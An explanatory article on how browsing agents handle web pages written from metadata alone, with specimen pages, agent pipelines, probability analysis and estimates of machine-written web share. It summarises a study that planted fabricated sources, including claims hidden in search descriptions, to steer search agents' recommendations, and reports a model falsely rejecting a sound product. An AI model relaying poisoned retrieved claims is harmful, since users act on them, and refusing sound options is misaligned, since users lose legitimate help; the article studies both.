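# Browsing agents and auto-generated web pages about content their generator never saw

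## What are these pages, and how does an agent come to read them?

A *browsing agent* is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and then answers or acts for a user, for example by comparing hotels, summarising a paper, ordering a product or installing software. Some of the pages it opens were written by programs that never saw what the pages describe. Such a program had only a video's title, a few tags or a line of search text to work from. People tend to call these pages "AI-generated", which conflates three properties that can each occur without the others: a machine wrote the page, the page is false, and the page contains no information about the thing it describes.

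A page's *subject* is the thing it describes, and its *generator* is the program, usually a language model or a template, that wrote it. *Metadata* is short data about the subject, such as its title, tags, date, address or file name. A *metadata-only page* comes from a generator that had the metadata but not the subject, and readers usually have to infer that a page was made this way. A *first-hand page* comes from a person or program that examined the subject. A *low-information page* tells a reader who already has the metadata little or nothing more, so whether a page is low-information depends on what the reader already knew.

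### Three specimens

*The Problem With Video Essays* is a web page with the same title as one or more videos. It opens with a discount code for buying a website or domain, followed by half a sentence about a "literacy and intellectual crisis" in the youngest generation and the rise of AI. Parts of this opening reappear under "Pop Culture Supporting Context" and "Entertainment Best Practice Notes", and again in a list of "Important details found". One of the three items in that list is an offer of PayPal Honey, a coupon extension for web browsers.

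A list of ten videos near the bottom of the page shows where the pieces come from. The discount code appears under "This is a video essay about video essays", the Honey offer under "The Problem With 'Video Essays'", and the literacy crisis under "the decline in literacy & rise in ai". The overview at the top combines the descriptions of two different videos as if they described one, and "Pop Culture Supporting Context" adds a third. Three entries in the list match the page's own title apart from capitals and quotation marks, and two of those have only a filler line in place of a description, so a reader cannot tell which video the page is about.

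The remaining text shows signs of a template. One sentence connects the title "with for broader topic coverage", omitting the related topic that should follow "with". One filler line has a stray space before its full stop, as happens when a program inserts a title into a sentence. Under "Common Questions", the page explains that the title "can have different answers" because sources may focus on different regions, dates, providers, versions or policies. The same answer would fit a page about a mortgage or a vaccine without editing. *Keycite Basics overview*, on another site, has a similar FAQ, with a note that the page is "generated dynamically" and advice to consult original sources.

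Very little of this is false. The answers hold for almost anything, and each scraped description presumably fits some video. But the page lacks information about its subject, because its generator worked from a title alone. The only real risk of error comes from combining descriptions of different videos, since a reader could easily attribute the literacy argument to the wrong one.

Other pages get the facts wrong. In *Low-quality FAQ sections on closed threads*, AxelBoldt complained to the discussion site Physics Forums about the question-and-answer (FAQ) sections at the foot of its closed threads. Under a thread on timescape cosmology, a proposal for doing without dark energy, AxelBoldt found the members' discussion reasonable and the FAQ "completely wrong". The site showed the FAQs only to visitors who had not logged in, so search engines picked them up, but the members best able to object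 would not normally see them. A later post reported that a Bing search for "timescape cosmology" returned the thread with a misleading *snippet* (the short text that a search engine shows or returns under a result's title) quoted from the FAQ.

AxelBoldt suspected that the FAQs were there for *search engine optimisation* (SEO), the shaping of pages so that search engines rank them higher. Greg Bernhardt, who removed them, said they were an AI test meant to provide basic information on each topic, and that they had proved unreliable. One member described the text as an FAQ about the thread's title, which suggests that the generator was never given the discussion, though nobody in the thread established whether it was.

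The last specimen concerns a research paper, which makes it possible to check the page against its subject. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted fabricated material among real search results and measured how often 13 language models went on to recommend what it promoted. OpenTrain AI's page about the paper carries the caveat "Generated from abstract + metadata only; no PDF parsing." An abstract is richer than a title, so this generator had more to work with than most. Its entries still compare badly with the paper:

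| Field | OpenTrain AI's page | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or dataset | "Not extracted" | 44 queries, 11 each on health, finance, consumer IT and law |
| Quality controls | "Not reported" | Human review of 528 planted sources; a second judge model re-marked a sample; a second generator model rewrote a sample |
| Agentic evaluation | "None" | 13 models, each running a search loop, with 308 cases per model |
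| Metrics | Success rate, jailbreak success rate | Attack success rate, output shift, stealth and, in a side study, false rejection rate |

These errors have two different causes. The generator did not have the full paper, and the abstract mentions neither the 44 queries nor the human review, so both are marked as not reported in the entries on benchmarks and quality controls. A reader will take that as a fact about the paper. The other two errors come from misreading the abstract. The entry for agentic evaluation is "None", although the abstract's first sentence is about "search agents" and the page quotes that sentence as evidence in four separate fields. The other error, "jailbreak success rate", appears nowhere in the abstract.

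Still, the page has a "Low trust" label and a notice telling visitors to check the source paper. Such a label is a *provenance signal*, meaning any label, watermark or signed record of where a text came from. The page also reproduces the full abstract, which is useful to anyone who has seen only the title. Readers who already know the abstract will find nothing new except a few mistakes. Some of the labels are ambiguous out of context. "Evidence quality: Low" refers to the material the generator had to work from, but a reader who sees only that line could take it as a judgment of the experiment.

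### Who wrote it, and what did they have?

Whether a machine wrote a page is independent of whether the page's author had seen the content it describes. The Physics Forums thread alone contains examples of three of the four possible combinations.

| | Author examined the subject | Author did not examine the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | AxelBoldt's complaint, from someone who had read both the cosmology thread and its FAQ | Another member's post stating that the FAQs were disguised advertisements |
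| Machine author | The "AI Thread Summary" at the top of the complaint thread | *The Problem With Video Essays* |

The generator of the machine summary must have had the thread's posts, because the summary mentions that the FAQs were removed and that logged-in users could not see them, and neither detail is in the thread's title. The summary does wrongly attribute a remark about the FAQs' resemblance to advertisements to "users", when one member asserted the resemblance and another disputed it.

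The member who mistook the FAQs for advertisements had looked at them, and the mistake was somewhat understandable because two Google ads appeared in the middle of the text. But the member's post was about where the FAQs came from, which looking at them could not establish. The *primary source* is the subject itself or the record kept by whoever is responsible for it. Here it was Bernhardt, who had not yet replied. So a person wrote confidently about something they had no access to, and was wrong. An agent that discarded machine-written text and trusted the rest would have rejected the accurate summary and kept this person's mistaken guess.

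### From a query to an action

Chen and colleagues formalize the agent's loop. A user gives the agent a task $t$. At each step $i$ the agent either issues a set of search queries $Q_i$ or stops and returns an answer $y$. For each query $q$ the search service returns a ranked list $P_q = (p_1, \ldots, p_k)$, and each result $p_j$ consists of an address, a title, a snippet and, when available, the text of the page. The agent can stop at every stage without having read the full page, and at nearly every stage without having seen the content the page describes.

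An agent may not search at all. According to Anthropic, Claude decides from the user's prompt when a search is needed, and it can search and read results many times before giving its final answer. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's guide to the tool that opens pages, adds that Claude does not fetch anything for open-ended questions that point to no particular page. If Claude neither searches nor fetches, its answer rests on what the model learned about the subject in training.

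When an agent searches, it gets a list of results. Agents in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, receive up to ten results per query, each with an address and a snippet. *DeepPlanner* (2025) gives its agent ten titles, addresses and snippets. The search tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returns only titles and addresses. The model then has to choose what to open by title, which gives an advantage to a page built around its subject's title.

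This is the first place where an agent can answer from a summary. *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes most earlier search agents as reasoning over one or a few snippets without ever opening a page. Newer agents can open pages but open few. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight models on 830 hard research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Depending on the model, the median run made 14 to 33 searches and opened one to three documents. Snippets made up 66–85% of the text in the model's working context, and opened documents made up 2–16%. Snippets also dominated when Liu and colleagues moved four of the models to live web search.

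These figures don't prove carelessness, because a long extract from a first-hand document may contain the answer. Snippets in the main experiment could run to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, far more than the two lines under an ordinary search result. The most accurate model, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches and two opened documents. The problem arises when the extract comes from a document that isn't first-hand, which the snippet alone may not reveal. A page's publisher can even supply the snippet separately from the body. One of the attacks that Chen and colleagues built puts a product claim in the page's description for search engines but leaves it out of the page itself.

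When the agent opens the page, a fetching tool downloads it and extracts the text, but some material can be lost. The tool Anthropic describes does not support pages that a site assembles with JavaScript in the visitor's browser. It may return an outdated stored copy, and it cuts long documents at a limit the developer can set. In one version, Claude can also write code that filters the text before any of it reaches the model. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors can also keep the tool from getting the full text. In Chen and colleagues' test collection, about 30% of the ordinary results had only snippet-level text for this reason.

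The same tool accepts only text and PDF files, so an agent with no other tools cannot watch the video essay. It can read a transcript if someone has posted one. Otherwise it depends on pages about the video, written by people or programs that may not have watched it either. The limit is stricter for a hotel or a physical product, which no tool of this kind can examine directly. For a hotel, the agent's best evidence is a record from whoever runs it or a report from someone who stayed there.

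Often a second model reads the page and reports its content to the agent. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* fetches the first segment of a page and returns a summary of what is relevant to the query. In *LiveBrowseComp* the agent provides a goal along with the address and receives a summary of the page written for that goal. Claude Code works in a similar way. Anthropic explains that for most pages Claude does not see the full text but puts a question to a separate model call, which reads the page and answers. Anthropic warns that the answer can leave out anything Claude did not ask about. When the main agent gives a whole task to a subagent, which has its own working context, the main agent receives only the final result.

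These arrangements save a lot of reading, but they also remove the cues that would make a reader suspicious. Say an agent asks such a tool whether the paper by Chen and colleagues reports any quality controls, and the tool opens the OpenTrain page. "Not reported" would accurately reflect the page, but the tool may leave out the caveat about the abstract because the agent didn't ask where the page's information came from. An agent relying on such a tool also wouldn't notice the missing word and the stray space on the video-essay page. The agent would then be writing from a short description made by another program, much as the generator did.

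The user sees an answer with links. With OpenAI's search tool, these links point to addresses from the search results, so a link does not establish that the model opened the page. A separate field lists every address the model consulted, usually more than the answer links to. The tool's record of actions is better evidence because it distinguishes searching, opening a page and finding text within a page, although it covers only the page itself. Developers can also restrict the tool to cached or indexed content, so that it fetches nothing live.

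*AX is the New AEO* (2026) examined how agents answer questions about businesses and found that when an agent hit a dead end on a business's own site, it answered from material found elsewhere about 99% of the time. On sites that agents could use easily, the business's own pages supplied 78% of the answer and web search supplied 12%. On other sites, the shares were 58% and 25%. Among the 1,056 businesses studied, agents averaged 1.8 searches for the most accessible and 4.5 for the least accessible. This is a correlation, and businesses with poor sites may differ from the rest in other ways. Some of what a web search finds is also reliable. The number of searches varied by agent too. Even on accessible sites, the open-source agent OpenClaw averaged 6.9 searches, while Claude Code averaged 0.1.

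The agent's final output may be a fact, a recommendation or a command. Chen and colleagues use *endorsement* for the step in which an agent turns retrieved text into something it expects the user to trust. In their side study of add-ons for agents, the endorsement was an install command. An agent can also cause problems by making the opposite mistake, a *false rejection*, in which it refuses to use a sound source or option. In the same side study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned down OpenClaw, a real product, in tests where nobody had planted anything.

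## How much can a page tell an agent if its generator saw only a title?

An agent can trust a page too much or too little, so it needs a standard for how far a page should change its beliefs. Probability theory provides one for pages generated only from metadata, such as a title. If the agent already has the metadata and the general knowledge that the generator used, the page should not change the agent's beliefs about the subject at all, however detailed it is and even if every sentence on it happens to be true.

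An agent might need to find out whether a hotel has a step-free entrance. From the hotel's name, address and star rating, and its general knowledge of hotels, the agent puts the probability at 0.6. Then it finds a page stating that the entrance is step-free.

### From the hotel to the page

Write $S$ for the fact the agent wants (whether the entrance is step-free), $M$ for the metadata and $P$ for the page. The hotel shapes its metadata, and the generator turns the metadata into a page:

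$$S \rightarrow M \rightarrow P$$

No arrow runs straight from $S$ to $P$, because the generator had no access to the hotel. It did have general knowledge, $K$, which its model picked up in training (that new hotels usually have level entrances, for instance), and most generators add some randomness in choosing words. Two hotels with the same metadata would therefore get the same page, give or take that randomness, even if one had a ramp and the other had six steps. In symbols,

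$$\Pr(P \mid S, M, K) = \Pr(P \mid M, K)$$

The vertical bar means "given". For someone who has $M$ and $K$, learning the truth about the entrance would not change the probability of any particular page. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, make the same argument about language models generally. A model's output depends on the source text, the training data and random noise, so it cannot reveal more about an outside attribute than the source text does, provided that the training data are independent of both the text and the attribute, which is not always the case.

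The *data processing inequality* is the general theorem behind this. In words, processing some data cannot increase what the data tell you about something else. In symbols,

$$I(S;P) \le I(S;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It has a definition in terms of entropy, $H$:

$$I(S;P) = H(S) - H(S \mid P)$$

$H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the entrance before reading the page, and $H(S \mid P)$ is the average uncertainty after reading it. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. So the left side of the inequality is how much a reader learns about the entrance from the page, and the right side is how much the same reader would have learned from the metadata. This version treats the generator's background knowledge, $K$, as fixed. If $K$ bears on this particular hotel, it belongs on the right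 side with $M$. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) set up the limit this way in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, for a learner with both observations and background information.

Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Count the information that the metadata and the page jointly hold about the entrance, once starting with the metadata and once starting with the page:

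$$I(S;M) + I(S;P \mid M) = I(S;P) + I(S;M \mid P)$$

The term $I(S;P \mid M)$ measures what the page adds about $S$ for a reader who already has the metadata, and the conditional independence above makes it zero. Because the last term cannot be negative, $I(S;M)$ is at least as large as $I(S;P)$. The first result matters more for an agent that has read the metadata, because it means the agent learns nothing more about $S$ from the page.

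### What one page is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 0.6 is odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose the answer on a first-hand page is yes for 90% of hotels with a step-free entrance and for 10% of hotels without one, perhaps because a guest came in by a side door. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises the odds to 13.5 and the probability to 0.93. Averaged over both answers, a first-hand page removes 0.51 of the agent's initial 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

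Now suppose the generator writes "yes" 80% of the time for hotels with this metadata, whatever the entrance looks like. The ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the probability stays at 0.6. The probability would also stay at 0.6 if the generator wrote "yes" 99% of the time.

The condition "for hotels with this metadata" matters because the generator may beat chance across all hotels. It may write yes more often for modern chains, which may well have more level entrances. The agent's estimate of 0.6 already accounts for that pattern, so the page gives the agent no further information. Pages for hotels that share this metadata are still right 56% of the time, but a generator that always wrote yes would be right 60% of the time.

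In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found an extreme version of this. They asked four leading models questions about images without supplying the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks. A small text-only model that they trained on questions about chest X-rays, again without the X-rays, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on questions it had not seen. Test questions contain clues that a hotel's name may lack, so these percentages don't carry over to web pages, but they do show how accurate a generator can be about content it never saw. Still, a doctor would learn nothing about the patient from the text-only model's answer beyond what could be inferred from the question and from how people usually write such questions.

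A page can also be wrong and still be informative. If a page comes from a source that reverses the truth nine times in ten, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and should lower the agent's belief to 0.14. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that a systematic liar's answers still depend on the truth in a regular way, while those of a source that answers at random do not. An agent that recognised the liar could reverse its answers, but reversing the answers of a metadata-only page would not help.

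### Three pages that agree

The agent searches again and finds three pages generated only from metadata, and all three answer yes. Given the metadata, neither their answers nor their agreement depends on the entrance, so the agent's belief should stay at 0.6.

Suppose instead that the agent treats web pages as mildly reliable, gives each yes a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies the ratios. The three pages raise the odds from 1.5 to 40.5 and the probability from 0.6 to 0.976. Two pages would bring the probability to 0.93, the belief that a first-hand page justifies, so the third makes the agent more confident than a report from someone who went there would. If the agent books on that basis, a traveller who uses a wheelchair still has a 40% chance of finding steps on arrival.

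The agent used the wrong ratio, and even with the right one it would be wrong to multiply once for each page. Suppose a listing the agent hasn't seen carries an "accessible" tag for 60% of hotels with step-free entrances and 20% of those without, and all three generators write "yes" exactly when they find the tag. The first page then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the agent's probability that the hotel has a step-free entrance to 0.82. The other two pages only repeat that the tag is there, so the probability should stay at 0.82.

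The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the general case while asking how a layperson should weigh experts who agree. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ now stand for a yes on each of two pages, $S$ for the entrance being step-free and $\neg S$ for its not being so. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(P_1, P_2 \mid S)}{\Pr(P_1, P_2 \mid \neg S)} = \frac{\Pr(P_1 \mid S)}{\Pr(P_1 \mid \neg S)} \times \frac{\Pr(P_2 \mid P_1, S)}{\Pr(P_2 \mid P_1, \neg S)}$$

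The last fraction is what the second page adds. It equals 1 for what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", a source that is as likely to follow another when the other is wrong as when it is right. Such a source's agreement adds nothing even if it follows the other in only 80% or 40% of cases, so an agent can't infer that pages are independent because they sometimes disagree. The same rule applies to copies of good pages. A first-hand page and two blind copies have a joint ratio of 9, which gives 0.93, while multiplying three nines would give 0.999.

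In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's conclusion, arguing that the principle about dependent sources is not true in general and that the formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. This objection doesn't affect the hotel arithmetic, because there we stipulated that the copying is blind. But an agent rarely knows how a real site chose what to copy. If a site repeated only listings whose details a guest had confirmed, it would repeat a yes more often when the yes was true. The last fraction would then exceed 1, and the agent should give the repetition some weight.

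Generators also garble what they receive. Suppose each of the three writes yes in 90% of cases when the tag is there and in 60% of cases when it isn't. One yes then raises the agent's belief only to 0.64, compared with the 0.82 that the tag itself would justify. Three yeses raise it to 0.71 if the generators garble independently. The extra pages help a little because they make it clearer whether the tag exists, but however many yeses the agent collects, its belief only approaches 0.82. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a parallel result for courts. As a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually less than 1.

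The generators' errors are probably not independent, even when each page comes from a different company's model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

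### When the agent cannot tell which kind of page it has

So far the agent has known how each page came about. Usually it doesn't. Suppose a quarter of the pages it might find are first-hand, the rest are metadata-only and nothing on them gives this away. The chance of a yes when the entrance is step-free is

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.825$$

When there are steps, the chance is

$$0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.625$$

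The likelihood ratio is 1.32, and one yes moves the agent from 0.6 to 0.66.

| What the agent knows about the page | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|
| It is first-hand | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| It is metadata-only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It has a one-in-four chance of being first-hand | 0.66 | 0.41 |

In this example, metadata-only pages seldom contain a no, so a no is more likely than a yes to have come from someone who looked at the content. The chance that the page is first-hand is 41% after a no and 19% after a yes, and a no shifts the agent's estimate about three times as far as a yes does. An answer that a generator would not have produced by default deserves more attention, at least if the agent has some idea of what the default is.

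Merdes and colleagues analyse a standard model of this situation, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised. In it a reliable source never errs, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at a fixed rate, $a$, whatever the truth. The agent revises its trust in the source and its belief in the claim together. With prior belief $h$ and prior trust $r$, its trust after a yes is

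$$r' = \frac{h r}{h r + (1 - r)\,a}$$

With the hotel's numbers, $h = 0.6$, $r = 0.25$ and $a = 0.8$, trust falls from 0.25 to 0.20. With the usual default of $a = 0.5$, it rises to 0.29. So an agent that assumes unreliable pages are equally likely to give yes or no will trust a page more for agreeing with what the agent expected, when it should trust the page less because the generator usually writes yes.

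Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither this model nor its main rival solves the problem of establishing a source's reliability from the source's own reports. In the hotel case, the agent can avoid this problem by learning how the page was made, which would replace the 0.66 with either 0.93 or 0.60.

### Where the argument stops applying

The page adds no information about its subject only if the agent has everything the generator had and the generator had no source of information about the subject other than the title, and either condition can fail.

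The simplest way such a page can give an agent new information is by passing on metadata the agent lacked, like the "accessible" tag or the abstract on OpenTrain AI's page. This matters most when the agent has seen little itself, such as after a search that returned only titles and addresses. The agent should still prefer the original listing if it can open it, because a garbled copy of the tag justified a confidence of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the tag itself.

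A *database field the agent cannot see* is harder to deal with. A booking site may hold a record in which the hotel's own staff ticked "step-free entrance", and a template may turn the tick into a sentence that looks like any other template text. If the staff are as accurate as the guests who write first-hand pages, that sentence has a likelihood ratio of 9, and an agent that dismisses it for its style makes a false rejection. This exception matters on sites that get records from the business itself, such as booking platforms, retailers and manufacturers' catalogues. It does not apply to a page pieced together from scraped descriptions, like *The Problem With Video Essays*. On sites between these two kinds, the agent has to judge whether the site is likely to hold such a record.

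A page may also supply *general knowledge*. If local building rules require level entrances in all hotels built after a certain year, and this is new to the agent, a page that mentions the rule should raise its belief that the hotel has one. The added information is about hotels of that age in general, not this one in particular. The gain is probably small for an agent built on a large language model, since it will have been trained on much of the same material as the generator. It is larger for a small model, or one whose training ended before the rule came in.

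Sometimes the generator has specific knowledge of the subject because its training data included it. A model that memorised guests' reviews of a famous hotel could write about the entrance from the hotel's name alone. Simnacher and colleagues looked for this kind of leak in two models' summaries of more than 50,000 German parliamentary speeches. All 16 of their tests indicated that the summaries carried information about the speaker's gender or parliamentary group beyond what was in the speech. Memorised transcripts would explain that, but the tests can't identify the cause. When the researchers improved the numerical representation of the speeches, one test statistic fell from 24.7 to 4.2, so at least part of the original signal was information in the speeches that the test had missed. Memorisation is plausible for web pages about well-known subjects, but hardly for a page about a guesthouse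 that opened last month.

Another objection is that computation can itself produce something useful. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) argues that a reader with limited computing power can gain usable information from processing, as when someone decrypts a message, and that this invalidates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues instead that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any, so nothing violates the inequality. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of what a reader with limited computing power can learn, which computation can increase. Much of the disagreement is over which quantity to call information. An agent can benefit from a page that translates a Hungarian listing or works out the walk from the station, if the agent could not or did not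 do this itself. But if the listing and the general knowledge behind the page don't settle the question about the entrance, no amount of computation will.

Finally, the existence of the page is weak evidence that its subject exists, since generators don't usually invent their titles. This can help when the user only half remembers a name, but how much it helps depends on where the titles come from. A page generated from a directory of licensed hotels is good evidence that the hotel exists. A site that makes a page for whatever people type into a search box would just as easily make one for a misspelt or invented hotel. Normally the page's existence is not evidence about the hotel's entrance. But if a site covers only hotels that an accessibility charity has inspected and approved, the hotel's presence there is some evidence about its entrance, even if the page's text is filler.

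## How much of the web is now written by machines?

The hotel example assumed that a quarter of the pages an agent might find were first-hand, but that number was invented. Researchers have instead measured how much of the web's text a language model wrote or edited, whether or not the model had access to the subject. The most careful estimate is about a quarter of all pages in August 2026. Among new articles, the share is about half.

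### All pages and new pages

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Open Pangram, a freely available detector, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from the July 2026 snapshot. Many pages in that snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among those dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The 35% figure is based on at most 1,500 pages, because only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study. Sites that date their pages may also differ from those that don't.

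The share also varied by type of address. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov sample had only 669 pages, so its figure comes from about five flagged pages.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a larger sample from the same archive, with 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots. They combined two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars, and corrected for both detectors' errors. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com and about 6% on .edu and .gov.

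Nearly four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the least-linked domains, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Some of these pages are probably good sources. If a hair salon uses a language model to write up its opening hours, the information still comes from the salon.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied only new pages, sampling those that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They tested the longest paragraph of each English page with Pangram v3, a commercial detector. The share of new pages classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted reached about 35% by mid-2025. A research grant from Pangram's maker paid for the use of the detector, which the researchers say they chose before applying for the grant.

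Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Averaging the results of three commercial detectors, Graphite found that 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were mostly AI-generated, and that the share had stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite, a marketing agency that works on SEO, suspects the share stopped growing because such articles do badly in search. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells companies a better way to get traffic.

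This plateau is hard to reconcile with the figures for the whole web. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023–2024 and has grown by 8.1 a year since January 2025. If a steady 50% of new articles were machine-written, the overall share would keep rising as new pages accumulated, but it should rise more slowly as it approached 50%. One possible explanation is that much of the recent growth is in pages that aren't articles, such as small-business sites.

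The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reported that 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 contained AI-generated content. Ahrefs used its own detector, which it was about to release to customers. According to a comment by Gandon (2026) on a World Wide Web Consortium discussion, 2.5% of the pages were purely AI-written, 71.7% were mixed and 25.8% were purely human.

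*AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify, an advertising measurement firm, counted more than five times as many low-quality AI-generated sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Monthly requests for ads on such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. These figures show growth, but calculating such sites' share of the web would require knowing the total number of sites. DoubleVerify has a commercial interest in advertisers worrying about where their ads appear.

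*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) measured the share of websites whose informational text is mostly machine-written, running the detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each site. The share was 20.9% among sites first archived in early 2026, up from 2.0% among those first archived in late 2022.

| Source | Share | Share of what | Detector | Why the figure is high or low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10% | English pages online in July 2026 | Open Pangram | Includes pages older than ChatGPT; no correction for missed text |
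| Bestvater and colleagues | 35% | The dated pages among these from after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | Leaves out old and undated pages |
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Includes old pages; leaves out nearly empty ones; corrects for error |
| Dolezal and colleagues | 35% | New English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | New pages only; includes AI-assisted text |
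| Graphite | 50% | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Articles only |
| Law | 74% | New pages, April 2025 | Ahrefs' own | Any AI text counts |
| He and Govindan | 21% | Sites first archived in early 2026 | Binoculars | Most of the site's text must be machine-written; misses the newest models |

These differences account for most of the spread. Ahrefs' detector classed 71.7% of pages as mixed, while in Graphite's sample Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles and GPTZero classed 6.4% as mixed. The samples differ, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. The detectors probably use very different thresholds for calling text mixed, so the 74% is a poor guide to how much a model contributed. The gap between the 10% and the 24% is also larger than the table suggests, and part of it comes from detector error.

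### What detector error does to an estimate

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of human-written pages that it flags, and its *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of machine-written pages that it catches. If the true machine-written share is $p$, the share of pages that the detector flags, $q$, is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Solving for the true share gives

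$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and flags 10% of all pages. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, the true share of machine-written pages is 0.09/0.89, or 10.1%, because the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out. If it wrongly flags 3%, the true share is 0.07/0.87, or 8.0%, and more than a quarter of the flagged pages are human-written.

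False positives matter most where machine-written text is rare. In He and Govindan's example, 5% of sites are machine-written. Even if a detector caught every one, a 1% false-positive rate would make about one in six of its flags wrong. This problem affects the Pew figures for .gov. Open Pangram flagged 0.2–0.4% of .gov pages from before ChatGPT, so perhaps a third to a half of the 0.76% it flagged in 2026 are false alarms.

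Researchers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on pages from before language models were in common use. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written test texts, but on real web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Without a correction, these errors would inflate estimates of how much of the web is machine-written. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. A newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so early AI text is unlikely to explain Open Pangram's higher rates.

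Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires text known to be machine-written that resembles what is on the web. On test sets it had not trained on, Open Pangram caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text and 36% of non-English text. Adjusted for 73% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, Pew's 10% becomes about 12.5%, still far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages a month later.

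Another part of the gap comes from nearly empty pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with too little text, which left 58% of the archive. If Pew's sample contained the same proportion of such pages, and none of them had AI text, its corrected figure would rise to about 22% of the remaining pages. The rest of the gap may come from the cut-off for flagging a page. Bestvater and colleagues chose theirs to match a commercial detector. It flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it may have missed more lightly edited pages. Neither study reconciles the two figures. The 24% is the better guide to the whole web because it allows for both kinds of error, and the 10% is best treated as a minimum.

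Detectors also do better in laboratory tests than on published pages. Graphite had three language models write articles from 100-word summaries, and its detectors missed fewer than 2% on average. Correcting for the error rates it measured would lower its estimate only from 49.9% to 49.6%. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found that Pangram correctly classified all 200 texts they had generated, but missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Some of those articles may have had human authors, since a second detector agreed with Pangram that 23 were human-written. If both detectors were right about all 23, Pangram missed only 12% of the machine-written ones.

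Free detectors miss more of the text written by newer models. The method of He and Govindan caught almost all the sites they made in April 2025 with Wix, a commercial website builder. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the method caught none of 67 new Wix sites. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but using it for the whole study would have cost over 300 times as much. Most of the labelled text that Visokay and colleagues used to measure sensitivity came from older models, so their 24% may be too low.

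### The forecast of 90%

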